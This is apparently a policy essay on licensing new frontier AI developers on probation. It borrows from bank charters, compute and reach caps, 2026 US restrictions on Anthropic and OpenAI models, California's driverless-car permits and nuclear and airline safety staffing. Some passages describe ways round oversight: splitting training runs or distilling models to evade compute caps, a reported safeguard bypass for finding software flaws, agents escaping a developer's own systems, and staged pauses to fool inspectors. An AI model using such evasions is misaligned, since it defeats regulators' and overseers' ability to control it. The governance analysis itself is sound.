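Congress has nevertheless started to loosen the conditions. The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law on 11 July 2026, authorises a pilot scheme for community banks with less than $10 billion in assets that get charters from 2026 to 2028 (Haas, Aguggia and colleagues, *Congress Passes 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act*, 2026). These banks could meet capital standards gradually over two years and depart from their business plans with approval. Haas and colleagues date these provisions from 7 January 2027, but Orrick's *21st Century ROAD to Housing bill becomes law without president’s signature* (2026) reports that most of the Act took effect immediately. The House has since passed another bill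 with a three-year phase-in, according to ABA Banking Journal's *House passes Main Street Capital Access Act* (2026).

Seay (2026), writing for S&P Global, notes that capital is often cited as the main reason so few new banks form, so the pilot may well bring in more of them. But it also shrinks the capital cushion that DeYoung credited for new banks being unusually safe at first. If he was right, more of the pilot's banks will fail early. The Act requires studies of the pilot's effects and of why so few banks form, which may eventually show whether the benefits of any additional banks outweigh the harm from any additional failures.

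### Opening under limits in Britain and Australia

American regulators mostly impose conditions on banks that are fully set up and may serve any customer. Britain and Australia also let a company start operating on a very small scale while it is still hiring, raising money or writing software.

| Scheme | Usual maximum | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK mobilisation, for banks | 12 months | £50,000 of deposits in total |
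| UK provisional licence, planned for other financial firms | 18 months | Caps on the amount and type of business |
| Australian restricted licence, for banks | Two years | A$2 million of deposits in total, A$250,000 per customer |

In Britain, a bank in mobilisation has its licence but may hold almost no deposits until the regulators agree that it is ready. Investors are more willing to fund the remaining work once the regulators have accepted the company in principle. Monzo, an app-based bank, got a restricted licence in August 2016, and the regulators lifted the limits in April 2017. Bank North, in Manchester, could not raise the money to leave mobilisation and began winding down in 2022. A failure at this stage does little harm to the public because the bank has hardly any depositors to repay.

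The time limit is less firm for a large company. Revolut already had millions of British customers for its payments app when it entered mobilisation in July 2024, and it was still in mobilisation more than a year later. It could wait because the app ran under a different permission and kept operating. A start-up with no other income and its regulator would both have been under far more pressure to finish.

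The provisional licence would bring a similar idea to firms that only the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates. HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (December 2025) explains that some start-ups can't meet every standard for authorisation at once, and can't raise money or hire good staff without permission to operate. The FCA would assess whether a firm can meet the standards while it holds the provisional licence, and leave much of the detail for later. In exchange, the firm would accept limits on its business and closer monitoring than a fully authorised firm gets.

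A firm without full authorisation after 18 months would lose its permission and have to stop, unless it had applied in good time, cooperated with the FCA and was still waiting for an answer. Every firm would have to show at the start that it could wind down in an orderly way. The Treasury also expects to exclude products, such as pension advice, whose harm may appear only after the licence has expired. Bad advice to a 40-year-old may do no visible damage for decades, so 18 months without complaints would not show that the advice was sound. The scheme needs an Act of Parliament, which the Treasury has promised only when parliamentary time allows.

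The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) granted Australia's first restricted banking licence to Volt in May 2018. Volt received a full licence in January 2019, and Xinja, another online bank, received one that September. In January 2020 Xinja launched a savings account that paid 2.25 per cent interest and quickly attracted several hundred million Australian dollars. But Xinja had no income from loans to cover the interest, and the new investment it was counting on did not arrive. In December 2020 it announced that it would give up its licence and return the deposits. Volt did the same in 2022 after it also failed to raise enough capital.

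Both banks passed the restricted stage, then got into trouble after getting a full licence. The restricted stage had tested whether they could prepare policies, systems and staff, but not whether they could earn more from lending money than they paid for it. In August 2021 APRA changed the rules so that a restricted bank must launch both a deposit product and an income-earning product, on a limited scale, before it can get a full licence. APRA also clarified how much capital new banks need as they grow, and told them to plan how they would return customers' deposits if they left banking.

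This was a sensible fix, although a few dozen small loans reveal little about how a bank will lend on a large scale. The original scheme had partly worked, because depositors at both banks got their money back. The losses fell on shareholders, who had accepted the risk.

### What an AI regulator could borrow

The rule that a bank needs consent to change its plan would work well for AI developers. A developer could submit a plan stating what it will train, how its staff will use the model and who will get access, then seek the regulator's consent before departing from it. Applicant B, for example, would need consent to raise the limits it had set on its own agents. But because models improve quickly, the plan would go out of date much sooner than Erebor's, and the regulator would have to review it every few months.

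APRA's 2021 rule suggests that, before leaving probation, a developer should have done each kind of work the full licence would allow, on a smaller scale. A developer that has only trained models has not shown that it can supervise agents with access to its own code, just as Xinja had not shown that it could lend.

Bank capital has no close equivalent in AI. A capital requirement as large as Erebor's $276 million would cover about a quarter of the losses from a $1 billion catastrophe, and it would give the owners something to lose. But a bank's losses are mostly money, which capital can absorb and deposit insurance can repay, whereas no payment can recover model weights that thieves have copied. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely more on caps that limit the damage a newcomer can do. The Treasury's rule on delayed harm would also be a reason not to let a probationary developer publish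 its weights.

An AI regulator would also have to choose the length of probation without failure rates like those in Lee and Yom's study of more than 1,000 banks. There are far too few frontier developers for such a study, and a developer with weak security may go years without a theft.

Closing a failed bank is also simpler than closing a failed AI developer. Once Xinja had returned its deposits, it posed no further risk to its customers. A bankrupt AI developer still owns its models, which its creditors will want to sell to the highest bidder.

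## Capping compute and deployment

Probationary licences use two kinds of cap. A compute cap roughly limits how capable a newcomer's models can become, and a reach cap limits who may use them and for what, much as a deposit limit keeps a new bank small while it proves itself.

### Three kinds of compute cap

A regulator could cap the computing used in a single training run, the total a developer uses in a year, or the size of the developer's cluster (the linked chips that can work on one job).

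| Limit on | What it restrains | How to check it | How a developer could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | The size of a single model | Training logs and on-site audit | Stop at the limit, then continue from the checkpoint as a "new" run |
| Yearly total | Experiments, failed runs and repeated fine-tuning as well | Cloud bills and chip counts | Use computing that belongs to another company |
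| Cluster size | How quickly the developer can train any model | Chip counts and electricity use | Link several smaller sites |

The first limit needs a rule about where a run ends. Applicant A, which plans 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, could otherwise split the training into three runs of 10<sup>26</sup>, each continuing from the last. The regulator would have to count every operation that went into a model, including those used to train earlier versions. Even then, a developer could train a small model on the answers of another developer's larger model, and the first developer's count would leave out most of the computing involved.

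A yearly total closes the first gap, but it also counts safety work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about a fifth more computing, which suggests that a developer close to its limit could free up a good deal of computing by monitoring less. Safety testing is a smaller problem. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, measured in Nvidia's older A100 chips, on automated attacks against the model's safeguards. At typical speeds that is about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, or 0.3 per cent of a 10<sup>26</sup> cap. A regulator could exempt testing on that scale without weakening the cap much.

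A limit on cluster size slows a developer's training but doesn't cap the total compute it can use. On 10,000 H100 chips, A's run would take about 29 months instead of 87 days, which would give inspectors far more time between checks. The limit should be in operations per second rather than chips, because newer chips are faster. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used this measure when it required companies to report clusters capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. But it counted only machines in a single data centre, and Google had already trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several.

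### Checking how much computing a developer uses

Cloud records are the easiest place to start, because providers already bill by the chip and the hour. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 69 million chip-hours, so a developer capped at that level but billed for 150 million would have to explain the rest. The bill doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or answering customers' questions. Some providers own part of the developers they serve, as Microsoft does with OpenAI, so the regulator should collect the records itself rather than wait for a provider to report a problem.

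A developer that owns its chips has no cloud bill to check, so the regulator could match the serial numbers on site against the manufacturer's sales records, then compare the count with the site's electricity use. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 need about 14 megawatts. If a developer reports 10,000 chips at a site that draws 40 megawatts, it probably has equipment there that it hasn't declared. But the site's electricity use can't reveal chips that the developer rents abroad through another company.

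To connect the chips to a particular model, inspectors have to go inside the data centre and read the logs that record which jobs were assigned to which machines. Yonadav Shavit proposed a stronger check in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). The developer saves copies of the model as it trains, and an inspector reruns a few stretches chosen at random. If a rerun doesn't end close to the next saved copy, the training log is probably false. The check takes fairly little compute because the inspector repeats only a small sample. It works only on runs the developer has declared, so the regulator still needs to account for all the chips.

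### How better methods erode a cap

A fixed cap becomes looser over time, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, a run at the cap after *t* years produces a model that would have needed *g*<sup>t</sup> times as much computing when the regulator set the cap. For a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, this gives:

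| Yearly improvement | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> |
| 6 times | 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | about 15 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 36 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

At the slower rate, the cap would delay Applicant A's model by only a year. Applicant B, which plans to use 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, would wait 33 months at the slower rate and 20 months at the faster one.

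In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their range was five to 14 months, which means a yearly reduction of between about fivefold and less than twofold. They measured how well models predict text, which may not track dangerous abilities. Later work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT suggests that much of the gain appears only in very large training runs, so a developer under a tight cap might benefit less than these figures imply.

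The regulator could keep lowering the cap to offset the improvement, to about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations after 18 months at the slower rate, or 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> at the faster one. But the licence would then tighten every year, when it is supposed to widen with good conduct. Some loosening is also harmless, because a model that was exceptional when the licence began may be ordinary 18 months later, when many companies sell something better and defenders have adapted to it. This does not apply to help with biological weapons, which is no safer when more models can give it. A compute cap therefore works best for the first year or so, with tests of what the model can do replacing it after that.

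### Why Applicant C barely notices

Under a yearly cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Applicant C could do its planned work on an open-weight model 20 times. The company that trained the original model did nearly all the computing behind C's product before C applied.

C also starts close to the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap varies with the test and changes whenever a developer publishes a strong model. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, a model three months behind can complete tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader can. C can then improve on the open-weight model with its own training and software.

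A cap low enough to stop C would be about $7 million of computing, which would also restrict many developers whose models are nowhere near dangerous. Counting the original training run of the model C downloaded against C's allowance would put C over the limit before it began. A strict compute cap might make the problem worse, because the easiest way for A to get a strong model would be to download one, as C does. The regulator can influence C more by limiting what C's agents may do and for whom.

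### What reach caps prevent

Reach caps can apply to customers, to the abilities that the developer switches on, or to the developer's own staff.

| Cap | Harm it limits | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | Fraud and other misuse on a large scale | One skilled attacker among the users |
| Vetted customers only | Misuse by strangers | Stolen accounts, and insiders at a vetted customer |
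| Barred uses | Errors where they would cost lives, such as in hospitals | Users who lie about their purpose |
| No tool access | Agents that damage outside systems | Dangerous advice that a person then follows |
| No release of weights | Copies that nobody can recall or keep safeguards on | Theft of the weights |
| Limits on internal use | Damage to the developer's own systems, and escape from them | Faults that appear during training |

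Limiting the number of users reduces the chance that one of them is dangerous. Suppose one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack. A model with 10,000 users would then have about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one such user, while a model with 10 million would have about 100. The real odds are worse, since attackers look for the most useful model. One user may also run a thousand agents, so the licence should limit how many agents run at once as well as the number of accounts.

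Vetting customers keeps out attackers who seek access to the model, as long as customers can't resell that access. A cloud platform that resells it to a million users may count as one vetted customer. Bans on particular uses are harder to enforce, because the developer has to work out what each user is doing, usually with automatic classifiers that also block some harmless requests.

The most important cap for a newcomer is a ban on releasing weights, because a release can't be undone. The ban is worth imposing on C too, even though the original model is already public, because C's modifications may be what makes its agents capable of an attack. A ban on tool access would close C's business, since its agents can't do anything without tools. C's licence could instead list the systems its agents may use, with more added as they pass further tests.

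Limits on customers would not have prevented the 2026 incidents that occurred before any public release, so a newcomer also needs limits on internal use. For A, these might allow only 50 employees to use a new model with tools, on machines with no internet access, before the rest of the staff get it.

### Washington's controls on Anthropic and OpenAI

In June 2026 the US government limited who could use models from two companies, although no statute gave it a licensing system for AI. The White House order of 2 June disclaimed any licensing requirement. It left the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models its voluntary framework covered, with the help of classified tests of hacking ability. Under the order, developers and the government would jointly choose the "trusted partners" that would get early access.

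Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

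The government's case rested on national security. According to a Reuters account relayed by Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. Mayer Brown adds that, according to public reports, an American company had told officials about a way round the safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write attacks on them. If officials believed this, they had good reason to act at once, because a company can restore a suspended service within hours but cannot undo an attack.

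Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It reported that it had received only a verbal account of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing the problem down, but the government published nothing that would let outsiders check. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* noted that even the order was not public.

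The limit also matched the danger poorly. An American criminal could bypass the safeguards as easily as a foreign one, while the order shut out foreign companies that wanted to find flaws in their own software. Congress wrote export law to regulate foreigners' access. A licensing statute could have let officials suspend only the risky functions.

On 26 June a second letter exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the rule on Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government lifted the restrictions on both models by the end of the month. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier, which it admitted would wrongly flag more routine coding requests. It also reported that the Commerce Department's testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), considered both the old and new safeguards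 extraordinarily strong. If so, the case for removing Fable 5 from the whole market looks weaker than it did on 12 June.

Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI agreed to limit who could use it. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked the company to restrict access to a small group of government-approved partners, the first such request to an American AI company before a release. The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) quotes a memo in which Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and argued that the restriction kept the model from people who defend computer systems.

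CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in early July, citing an unnamed source, that the administration had given OpenAI its approval, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." Even if that is right in law, OpenAI had an obvious reason to treat the request as more than advice, because it agreed to the limit two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's best models off the market.

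### Secrecy and favouritism

The administration finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline but refused to disclose the contents or who had seen them, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Some secrecy is defensible, because a published test of hacking ability would show attackers what to try and let developers train their models to pass. That reason doesn't justify hiding the procedure, such as how long a review takes, who decides and how a company can appeal.

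Secret rules also favour companies that already have people in Washington. A newcomer can't prepare for a review whose rules it has never seen, and it may not know which official to call. Stan reports that the companies that had read the framework were large, while developers of open-source models were largely left out (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, 2026). A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework.

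The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could secretly reward friends and punish enemies. In one hypothetical example, the government names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. In another, it blocks one company's model but lets a rival in which the president's family has invested go ahead. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to compulsory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, if a statute makes the process transparent and fair.

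The legal basis is uncertain too. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had long treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, and that a bill pending in Congress would extend the law to cover it. An Anthropic customer, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order.

A newcomer would have suffered more than either company did. Anthropic kept selling its other models during the roughly 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable, and OpenAI still had GPT-5.5. A company with one product would have had no revenue and no idea how long the restriction would last. A probationary licence could reduce some of this harm by setting in advance both the first reach cap and the evidence needed to raise it. The later White House accord does little for newcomers, because it binds only the companies that sign. Officials have since met the signatories,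 who agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, all of which are already large.

### California's permits for driverless cars

California publishes its rules for widening a driverless-car permit. A company must first test its cars with a driver at the wheel, then without one, before it can apply to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to deploy them. Each step removes one protection, and the company brings evidence from the step before. The current rules, adopted in April 2026, set minimum test distances on public roads.

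| Vehicle | Miles with a test driver | Miles without a driver | Further miles to widen a deployment permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars and other light vehicles | 50,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Low-speed vehicles | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Heavy trucks | 500,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

The company must also describe its safety case and hand over data on collisions, hard braking and vehicles that got stuck. By Covington's (2026) calculation, a truck maker must drive at least 200,000 of the million test miles in California and can drive the rest elsewhere.

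A deployment permit for self-driving cars covers stated conditions, and the cars must be unable to drive themselves outside those conditions. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists the changes that the DMV must approve before a company can put them on the road. They include a new area or type of road, longer hours, an increase of more than 15 miles an hour in top speed, and the removal of a restriction such as one on bad weather. If something goes wrong, the DMV can reduce the fleet's size, area or hours, or require a person in each car again, without suspending the whole permit. It can do this immediately if the danger is imminent, but must hold a hearing within 21 days if the company asks for one.

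Cruise, owned by General Motors, gained permissions in these stages and later lost some of them. In 2021 the DMV let it deploy driverless cars in parts of San Francisco at night, at up to 30 miles an hour. In August 2023 another regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, let it carry paying passengers across the city at all hours. San Francisco had asked the commission to require proof of safety first, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Because the two regulators had overlapping powers, a company could gain wider permission from one while the other still had doubts. An AI law should give the decision to a single body.

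On 2 October 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it and dragged her about 20 feet. According to California DMV (2023), the video Cruise showed officials the next day ended at the first stop, and they learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said at the time that it had shown them the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that the company's staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had not pointed out the dragging.

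The DMV suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023 but let the company keep its permit for testing with a safety driver (California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023)). Cruise could continue to work on the fault and collect evidence under that permit. The suspension had no set end, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024. One ground for the suspension was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. A failure to disclose should likewise be grounds for reducing an AI developer's permissions, whether or not the original accident was the developer's fault.

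The mileage requirements can't show that a car is safe from rare accidents. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no more deadly than human drivers. Cruise had driven several million miles without a driver before the crash, far more than today's rules require. The requirements still help to find common faults and keep the company under observation for a while. An AI regulator could likewise require agents to complete a set number of hours of monitored work before they were allowed a new tool, but it should not treat those hours as proof that the agents won't cause a catastrophe.

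California's rules also rely on limits that outsiders can see. Anyone on the street can notice a driverless car in the wrong district, and the police can stop it. Only the developer's records would show that a model had answered someone who was not an approved customer, so the regulator would need access to those records from the first day of the licence.

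## Requiring independent safety staff

Caps limit how much harm a newcomer can do, but somebody inside the company still has to notice when a model behaves dangerously. A staffing condition would require the developer to employ people who can recognise this, report it to someone with authority and stop the work themselves if necessary.

Independent safety staff achieve little if they can't act. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, engineers suspected that debris had damaged a wing and asked for images of it in orbit, which managers did not obtain. The official investigation found that NASA's safety staff attended the meetings but stayed largely passive, and that they relied on funding from the shuttle programme whose risks they were checking.

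### Safety posts on British nuclear sites

British nuclear licences regulate both who works on a site and how they are organised. Condition 12, set out in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), allows only suitably qualified and experienced people to do work that could affect safety. The licensee must also, where appropriate, appoint "duly authorised persons" to supervise operations, and ONR can have one removed by telling the licensee that the person is unfit.

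Condition 13 requires a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of the licensee's operation. At least five members, including an independent one, must attend each meeting. ONR approves the committee's terms of reference, can veto any member and receives a full record of each meeting within 14 days. The committee only advises, so the licensee may reject its recommendations, but must tell ONR as soon as practicable that it intends to do so, and why.

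One outsider among seven members gives the committee little independence. The duty to report rejected advice matters more, because a manager who wants to ignore the committee knows that ONR will see the reasons and may still have to decide whether to release a hold point.

Condition 36 requires the licensee to have enough money and people to run the site safely. The licensee must also classify changes to its organisation by their importance to safety and justify them in writing, and ONR can order it to halt a change. Under a similar condition for AI, before growing from 100 to 1,500 staff, Applicant B would have had to explain who would train and supervise the new people.

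Nuclear licensees track their staffing with a nuclear baseline, a record of the structure, posts and skills that the site needs for safety. The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), an industry guide, recommends that the baseline describe a fully capable organisation and not just the minimum for safe operation. If a test requires one person and only one employee knows how to run it, the company meets the minimum but can't run the test when that employee falls ill or resigns.

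The guide cites Longford, an Esso gas plant in Australia where an explosion killed two workers in 1998. Esso had earlier moved key experts away from the plant without properly considering the consequences. An AI developer could make the same mistake more easily, by moving its best testers to a product team for a month before a launch.

### Named managers at American airlines

Large American airlines must fill five full-time posts: director of safety, director of operations, chief pilot, director of maintenance and chief inspector. The rule is *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, published in the eCFR, an online edition of federal regulations. The airline must name the holders in its manual and tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 10 days of any change or vacancy.

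The FAA can approve fewer or different management posts if an airline shows that it can still operate with the highest degree of safety. According to eCFR's *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 135 of this chapter*, smaller commuter and charter operators need only three posts, none of them a director of safety, and an operator with a single pilot needs no management posts.

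The FAA created the post of director of safety in December 1995 so that one person would keep an airline's most senior managers fully informed about safety. It preferred an independent, full-time director but accepted that a manager at a smaller airline might also hold another post. The rule requires each airline to set out the director's authority in writing. A separate regulation sets minimum experience for the other four required posts but not for the director of safety. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that by January 2000 some in the industry wanted a more specific definition of the post, and three aviation groups had jointly recommended that the FAA issue guidance. An AI regulator that required a safety director without defining the role would probably face the same complaint.

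### Safety posts in AI companies

Representative Jayapal's National AI Charter framework would require each company to have an independent chief safety officer who reports to the board. Broadband Breakfast reports that the board would also include a technical safety specialist, and that executives would certify safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. In a release by Swenson (2026), *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI*, Jayapal's office describes the charter's terms as a condition of staying in the industry. Losing the right to operate is a severe penalty for leaving the safety officer post vacant, so a regulator would also need milder penalties.

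The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary and one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Its signatories promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. They promised to "empower" the internal team, but the four commitments, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), don't specify the team's size, who can dismiss its head or whether it may stop a training run. Reuters reports that the companies agreed to form the teams by the end of December 2026 and will aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027.

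This arrangement resembles the "three lines of defence" that banks use. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, applied that approach to AI companies in a 2022 paper. The researchers and engineers who build a model manage its risks day to day, a separate risk team advises and challenges them, and internal auditors check whether the whole system works. In a 2023 paper, Schuett argued that frontier developers need internal auditors who report to the board rather than to senior managers. He thought such auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the danger and receive complaints from whistleblowers. The accord's internal team must test the controls and also ensure that faults get fixed. This blurs the separation between checking and managing, because the team could end up assessing repairs that it directed.

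In 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that the three lines of defence model had given banks a false sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.

The law currently does more to protect safety staff who report dangers than to give them power. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who assess critical risks and report serious dangers. Only developers with more than $500 million in revenue must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, which leaves out most newcomers. The June draft of the House bill also included a ban on retaliation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). These protections help employees after they report a danger, but don't give them the authority to halt a run immediately.

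### A sample condition for Applicant B

In the illustrative condition below, the named posts come from the airline rules, the duty to explain rejected advice comes from the nuclear rules, and the regulator's say over appointments comes from Erebor Bank's charter.

| Subject | What B must do |
|---|---|
| Named posts | Employ a full-time chief safety officer and full-time heads of model testing, containment and internal audit, and get the regulator's non-objection before appointing each |
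| Numbers | Before a run starts, have safety staff equal to 3 per cent of all staff, plus five for each full doubling of the planned run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Stopping work | Let the chief safety officer, or a deputy on duty at any hour, pause a run or disconnect agents. Only the board's safety committee may overrule them, after sending the regulator its reasons |
| Reporting line | Have the chief safety officer and the head of internal audit report to a committee of directors who hold no executive job, and meet it without other executives every quarter |
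| Departures | Tell the regulator within two working days of a vacancy in a named post, and before any dismissal from one takes effect. Start no frontier run while the chief safety officer's post is empty |
| Pay | Pay the four named people in cash only, and give no safety employee a bonus that depends on launches, revenue or the company's valuation |

B has 1,500 staff, so the first part of the formula requires 45 people. Its planned run of 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations is 20 times the starting level. That includes four full doublings, which add another 20 people, for a total of 65. The formula counts compute as well as headcount because AI systems may do much of the research. It counts doublings because a model trained with twice the compute doesn't need twice as many testers. The licence would also have to define safety staff, perhaps as people who spend most of their time testing models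 for dangerous abilities, containing them or monitoring them. Otherwise, B could reach 65 by relabelling its lawyers and content moderators.

The power to stop a run is the most expensive part. On 400,000 H100 chips, B's run would take about 145 days, and each day's pause would cost about $19 million in rent unless B could use the chips for something else. If the only harm at stake were a catastrophe costing $1 billion, a one-day pause would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of that catastrophe by at least about two percentage points. But the chief safety officer would lean against pausing, because everyone at B would notice $19 million wasted on a false alarm and nobody could be sure that a justified pause had prevented anything. The condition therefore lets the officer pause a run before explaining why, and gives the power to overrule the pause to the board committee instead of the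 executive responsible for the run's deadline.

### Titles without power

OpenAI has shown how a safety team can lack the resources to do its job. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on controlling very capable AI. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that it had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team, and Fortune reported that it had never received the promised share. The sample condition would not have prevented this, because it sets staff numbers but not their resources. B's licence should therefore also reserve computing power for safety tests, with the amount written into the plan that the regulator approves.

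A developer can also replace a troublesome officer. HBOS, a British bank, removed its head of regulatory risk, Paul Moore, in 2004 and put an executive with a sales background in charge of risk. Moore claimed that he lost his job for warning about the bank's sales culture, which HBOS denied. The regulator knew about the dispute but accepted a review that HBOS had commissioned from KPMG, its own auditor. Four years later the bank needed a rescue. Most of its losses came from corporate lending, which was not Moore's main complaint, so keeping him might not have saved it. Even so, a regulator notified of a dismissal should interview the departing officer rather than rely on a review by somebody the company pays.

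### Scarce people and divided loyalties

Qualified people may be hard to find. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety. The number has probably grown since, but B alone would need 65 people, more than a tenth of that estimate. If B has ten now and can hire four a month, it will take about 14 months to reach 65. B might then poach staff from other developers, which would improve its own record and weaken theirs.

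Secondment, in which another organisation lends its staff, would shorten the wait. American nuclear operators have lent employees to their industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, since they founded it after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. If secondees could fill up to a third of B's posts for the first 18 months, B would need 44 employees of its own and could reach that number in less than nine months. B's managers would also have less power over secondees, who have a job to go back to. But secondees would know B's systems less well than its own employees do. They would also have to come from universities, auditors or a public pool, because B won't want a rival's employee to read its code.

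The Nuclear Industry Safety Directors Forum recommends that a licensee keep its core safety capabilities in-house, including internal regulation and enough expertise to judge what contractors supply. B could therefore use secondees to run tests, but the four named people and the deputies who can stop a run should be employees.

Shares are harder to deal with. If the chief safety officer holds 0.1 per cent of a company worth $10 billion, a launch that raises its value by a tenth would earn the officer $1 million, which could be more than a year's salary. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. A pending share sale would have made many of them rich, though they had other reasons too. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but took him back within five days.

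Barring every safety employee from owning shares would drive good candidates to companies without the restriction, and start-ups often pay staff in shares because they are short of cash. The sample condition therefore limits the cash-only rule to the four people with the most power. They would still worry about losing their jobs if B ran out of money, and no pay rule can remove that worry.

The burden on small firms depends mostly on how the regulator sets the required number of safety staff. The table compares a flat requirement of 20 with the sample formula. It assumes that each safety employee costs $500,000 a year, that Applicant A has 200 staff and that Applicant C has 80.

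| Applicant | Flat rule | Share of yearly spending | Formula | Share of yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.8 per cent | 11 | 0.5 per cent |
| B | 20 | 0.8 per cent | 65 | 2.4 per cent |
| C | 20 | 17 per cent | 3 | 2.5 per cent |

The flat rule would take a sixth of C's budget and require too little of B. Even under the formula, C's three people could not fill four senior posts separately. C could combine posts, as small airlines do, or share a chief safety officer with two similar companies. But C's agents would keep running on days when the shared officer was elsewhere, so C would still need an employee with the power to disconnect them.

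### Signs of real authority

An inspector can look for several signs that safety staff really can stop work.

| What the inspector examines | Real authority | Authority on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses in the past year | Several, including some false alarms | None, although the logs contain near misses |
| Dates on safety reports | Earlier than the decision to launch | Later than the announcement of the launch |
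| An unannounced drill at night | The deputy on duty stops a run within minutes | The deputy has to wake a manager who has the password |
| Requests for computing | Tests wait about as long as product work | Tests wait until the launch is over |
| Careers of people who objected | Normal pay rises and promotions | Transfers and resignations |

A lack of pauses in the first few months is weak evidence that safety staff lack real authority. If staff with that authority paused work at random times, four times a year on average, the chance of no pauses would be 37 per cent over three months but only about 2 per cent over a year. A developer that knew that inspectors counted pauses could stage a few harmless ones before each visit. An inspector would be harder to fool if they picked several near misses from the logs, asked who had noticed each one, and checked how soon the work stopped.

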